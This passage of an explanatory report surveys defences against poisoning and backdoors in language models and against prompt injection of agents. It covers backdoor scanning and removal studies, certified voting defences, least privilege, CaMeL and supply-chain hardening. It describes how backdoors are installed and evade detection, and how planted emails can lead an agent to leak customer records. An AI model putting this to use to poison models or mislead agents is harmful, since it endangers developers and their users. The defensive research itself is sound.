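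Their tests covered fixed triggers that the model had learned through fine-tuning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter rather than a particular phrase. Only one of 512 outputs drawn from the model without a prompt related to the backdoor, and that output would not have triggered it. The study didn't run Microsoft's full scanner, but the result suggests that the scanner's first step may find little when the trigger is a topic.

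Backdoors from earlier training may be harder to find. The 250 documents in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues were a tiny part of each model's training data, so a model might not reproduce them as readily as fine-tuning examples. An attacker can also edit a model's neurons directly, without training it on poisoned text that it could later reproduce. Microsoft says the scanner can't examine models available only over the internet, and recommends it as one of several defences.

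### Removing a backdoor

Even when defenders know the trigger, they may not know which part of the model to change. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that made models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. The researchers divided the models' internal activity into simpler features. Some features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the response. Disabling some other features did suppress the language switch. A defender who disables only the features that recognise the trigger might therefore leave the backdoor working.

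More general treatments don't require this knowledge, but they can damage the model. *TARE* (2026) put a backdoor into a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in eight separate runs and tested two treatments: further training of the whole model, and *fine-pruning*, which deletes part of the network and then retrains the rest. Each treatment removed the backdoor in seven of the eight runs. In the two failures, the backdoor still worked 9% and 25% of the time.

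Further training lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 8.7 points, and fine-pruning lowered it by 14.7. The researchers also treated matching models they had never poisoned. The comparison showed that removing the backdoor accounted for only 1.4 points of an average loss of 11.5, and that the treatments caused the rest in clean models too. If a company treated every downloaded model as a precaution, the models would therefore lose most of those points even if none had a backdoor. Treating only the models the company has good reason to suspect makes more sense.

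### Outvoting poisoned examples

Developers can also limit the influence of poisoned examples without finding them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) describes a way to do this for classifiers, with a mathematical guarantee. The developer divides the training data into separate parts and trains one model on each. A hash of each example determines which part it goes into, so adding an example doesn't move any of the others. The models then vote on each input, and the answer with the most votes becomes the output.

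Adding one poisoned example changes one part of the data, and so at most one model and one vote. Suppose 1,000 models vote on whether a file is malware, and 620 say yes while 380 say no. At worst, each poisoned example moves one vote to the other side, which narrows the lead by two:

examples tolerated = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) ÷ 2

The lead here is 240, so 120 poisoned examples can produce a 500–500 tie but can't put the wrong answer ahead. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes a rule that breaks ties by choosing whichever answer comes first in a fixed list, so the guarantee covers 120 examples if the right answer comes first and 119 if it doesn't. It covers only about half as many if the attacker alters existing examples, because the altered version can land in a different part from the original and one alteration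 can then change two votes.

The guarantee also applies to backdoors, provided the trigger can't fool models trained on clean data. It is calculated separately for every input because some votes are closer than others. In one set of experiments in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, the guarantee held for at least half of the test images even when more than 500 training images were added or removed. In a second set, it held for only 20 such changes.

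*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by training several models on each example. Each model trains on more data, and the attacker can't freely choose which combination of votes one example affects. This requires more training.

In the malware example, 250 poisoned examples would exceed the guarantee of 120. A guarantee against 250 would need a lead of 500 votes, such as 750 to 250. But an attack that exceeds the guarantee might still fail, because the guarantee covers the worst case, in which one bad example can completely control a model. Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents were too few to install their backdoor. If 250 documents were spread over 1,000 parts, most models would be trained on none of them. If it took 250 documents to poison each model, an attacker would need about 120 × 250,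 or 30,000, to reach a tie. This is a rough extrapolation, since those experiments didn't involve models trained on such small parts.

This defence is impractical for training a large language model from scratch. The largest model in the 250-document experiments had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting that text among 1,000 models would give each one 260 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of 13 million parameters, which is far too small for a useful assistant. The developer could train 1,000 full-size models instead, but each would have too little training text, and all 1,000 would have to run for every token of every answer.

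Text also makes voting harder, because an answer consists of many tokens and the models can disagree at each one. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) adapts the method by calculating how many poisoned examples an attacker would need to make the system produce a particular harmful word or phrase. In one test, the adapted method guaranteed safety against nine poisoned examples in more than 90% of cases, over stretches of at least 20 tokens. In another, it certified an agent's tool calls with 0.5% of the data poisoned. The method adds little computation to training but a lot to running the system.

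Voting may therefore be practical for fine-tuning, where a developer can train several small add-ons to one base model. It would not protect against poison in the base model, because all the voters would share that model. Nine examples is also far fewer than the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues needed for a success rate above 80% on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Limiting what a misled agent can do

*Least privilege* means giving each person, program or agent only the permissions that its current task requires. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the help-desk agent answers email and can read all 50,000 customer records. An attacker sends it 1,000 emails with planted instructions, each with a 1% chance of making it leak every record. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99^1,000, or more than 99.99%. A filter that blocks 90% of the emails that would have worked would reduce that chance only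 to about 63%.

Now suppose that ordinary software, not the model, decides which records the agent can open, and allows only the record of the customer who sent the email. An attacker can fool the agent as easily as before, but gets only their own record unless they forge another customer's email address or take over that customer's account.

The same principle applies to people and programs that handle the data pipeline. A program that checks a dataset shouldn't be able to rewrite it, and a contractor who writes training examples shouldn't be able to edit other people's. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that test results need protection too, because a list of a model's weak spots would help an attacker.

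When an agent has to read untrusted text and also use powerful tools, developers can separate the two jobs. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, CaMeL. One model sees the user's request and writes a plan, but never reads the untrusted text. A second model reads that text and extracts details such as an address or a date, but has no tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each detail came from and checks this against a set of rules before using a tool. A rule might forbid sending a private file to an address that came from an incoming email.

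On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for testing agents against prompt injection, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. That is a fairly small loss for a guarantee that doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. However, someone has to write the rules, and a careless rule can still let data out. The design also doesn't check whether what the system tells the user is true, so the assistant can still repeat a false support number from a planted passage.

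Measures that are easier to implement stop fewer attacks. Fixed templates, for example, only partly protected log summaries, and they removed the free-form text that makes such summaries attractive. Defences that rely on a model to recognise malicious text generally do much worse against attacks designed to evade them.

Requiring human approval is another limit. It works best for rare and serious actions, because a person who has to review hundreds of an agent's requests a day is likely to stop reading them. Smith and Ingram go further and advise limiting all automation in agents. That would reduce the risk but also remove much of the reason for using agents.

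### Isolated builds, approvals and delays

After the attacks of early 2026, GitHub, which also runs npm, made several changes that limit what an intruder can do after getting into a build system. Since June, it has prevented jobs that strangers can start from writing to the cache that more trusted jobs use. This blocks the method the TanStack attacker used.

npm also introduced *staged publishing* in May. A new version waits until a maintainer approves it with a second proof of identity, so a token stolen from the build system is no longer enough to release software. A TanStack maintainer would have had good reason to refuse new versions from two release jobs that had failed their tests. But projects have to switch the feature on, and an approval rule helps only while it stays in force. LiteLLM had relaxed its own rule a few days before the attacker arrived in October.

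Waiting before installing updates is a simple defence against package attacks. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating a project's components, now waits until a release is at least three days old, except for security fixes. A three-day delay would have protected users from the malicious LiteLLM versions of March and the unauthorised Cline package, both of which were gone within hours. It would not have helped users of Trivy's add-on, because the attackers' code arrived under old version labels.

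Delays rely on somebody else noticing the problem in the meantime. That is a reasonable assumption for a package that steals passwords from thousands of machines, but much less so for a model with a hidden backdoor, which might look normal for months. GitHub gives no figures for how many attacks its changes have prevented.

### Recovering from tampering

If someone tampers with a model, the developer needs a clean version to return to. Suppose a training run lasts 100 days, an intruder starts adding poisoned data on day 40, and the developer discovers it on day 90. With a checkpoint from day 39, the developer has to repeat 51 days of training. If the oldest saved checkpoint is from day 60, the developer has to start over.

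To protect old checkpoints from an intruder, the developer should sign them when saving them and keep copies that the training system can't overwrite. The training data and code need the same protection, because a clean checkpoint is of little use if the next step loads the same poisoned examples. The developer should also practise a full recovery, because an untested copy may be unreadable or lack the settings needed to resume training.

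A developer needs detailed logs to work out when the tampering began and so choose the right checkpoint. Grafana Labs, a software company that the TanStack attack reached on 11 May, gave the security firm Mandiant access to its logs, and Mandiant found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code delivered to users. An AI developer would need similar records of who changed each dataset and checkpoint.

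A company that uses models has more to clean up after an attack. It may have to restore its retrieval store, remove the attacker's instructions from its agents' memories and delete infected files that the agents could read again. It also has to replace every exposed credential, a step that staff at Trivy, LiteLLM and Cline did not complete. GitHub now lets large organisations revoke all of a user's credentials at once, which makes that mistake less likely.

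### What law and official guidance require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires *high-risk* AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and medical devices, to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree throughout their lifecycle. It also requires providers, where appropriate, to have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Systems that keep learning after release also need protection against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later training.

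The article sets a goal and leaves the methods to providers and technical standards, so it doesn't require backdoor scanning, voting or any particular form of provenance. This is sensible because the methods change quickly, but it makes it hard to say in advance how much protection is enough.

The Act's original 2024 text applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2027 to those that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Companies should check the current legal text before relying on either timetable. Separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. They include adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

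The joint guidance *AI Data Security*, which US and allied agencies published in May 2025, has no application date because it is advice and not law. Besides the hashes and snapshot measures described earlier, it recommends that organisations:

- record where their data came from and keep a signed log of changes that nobody can rewrite
- sign each trusted revision of a dataset, using methods that should withstand quantum computers
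- encrypt data and restrict access according to its sensitivity
- run AI systems on trusted infrastructure and reassess the risks regularly.

These measures help when an intruder edits a dataset that a company has already checked. A signed log would show the change, and strict access controls might prevent it. The measures help much less if a crawler collected a false page before anyone signed the dataset, because the signature would then protect the poisoned version.
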